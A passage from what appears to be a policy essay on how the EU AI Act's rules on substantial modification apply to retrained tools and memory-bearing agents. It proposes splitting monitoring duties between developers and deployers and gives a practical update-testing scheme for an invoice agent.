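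He was writing about the Commission's proposal, and the final Act's rules on substantial modification close part of this gap. If an update that the developer hadn't planned for removes the warning about poor audio, it affects the tool's compliance with Article 14 and is probably a substantial modification. The developer must then assess the tool again, so no extra duty is necessary.

According to Nannini and colleagues, monthly retraining isn't a substantial modification if the developer foresaw, tested and documented it. But the retrained tool might handle Polish accents better and bad phone lines worse, and recruiters would then be listening for the wrong fault. Laux's argument is strongest here, because only the developer knows what has changed. The Act requires the developer to keep managing risks and to monitor the tool after sale, but doesn't clearly require it to delay an update until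 its customers' overseers are ready.

The rules are hardest to apply when a system changes without anyone installing an update. An agent that remembers earlier tasks, for example, may gradually start to behave differently. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU product law depends on a distinct event. Under the Commission's non-binding *Blue Guide* to product rules, a software change makes a product new only if it alters the product in a way the original risk assessment didn't anticipate, the danger changes or increases as a result, and somebody then supplies the product or puts it into service. An agent whose behaviour changes while it is already in use may never meet the last condition. Nannini and colleagues recommend that developers save the agent's tools, memory and rules at intervals, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and set thresholds that trigger a new assessment.

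Laux is right that developers need further duties, but assigning them "case by case" is a poor approach because a developer might learn of its duty only after something has gone wrong. Assigning each duty to whoever controls the change would be clearer. The developer would announce each update and say which errors had become more or less common. The deployer would watch for drift caused by its own data and instructions, using monitoring tools that the developer supplies.

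CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines should also settle whether a deployer that writes an agenda for its agent could be modifying the system, which Baum and colleagues leave open. If so, a company that set careful limits could take on the developer's duties, which would give it a reason to set none. The guidelines should say that a deployer isn't modifying a system when it uses settings the developer provided for this purpose.

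A company can ask in its contract for 30 days' notice of updates and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. To test the invoice agent, it could keep 100 old invoices, 20 of them with known faults. If the old version referred 18 of the faulty ones to a person and the new version refers only 11, the company should refuse the update or lower the amount the agent may pay by itself. If the developer doesn't let customers postpone updates, the company should lower that amount on the day of each update and restore it only after the agent passes the test.
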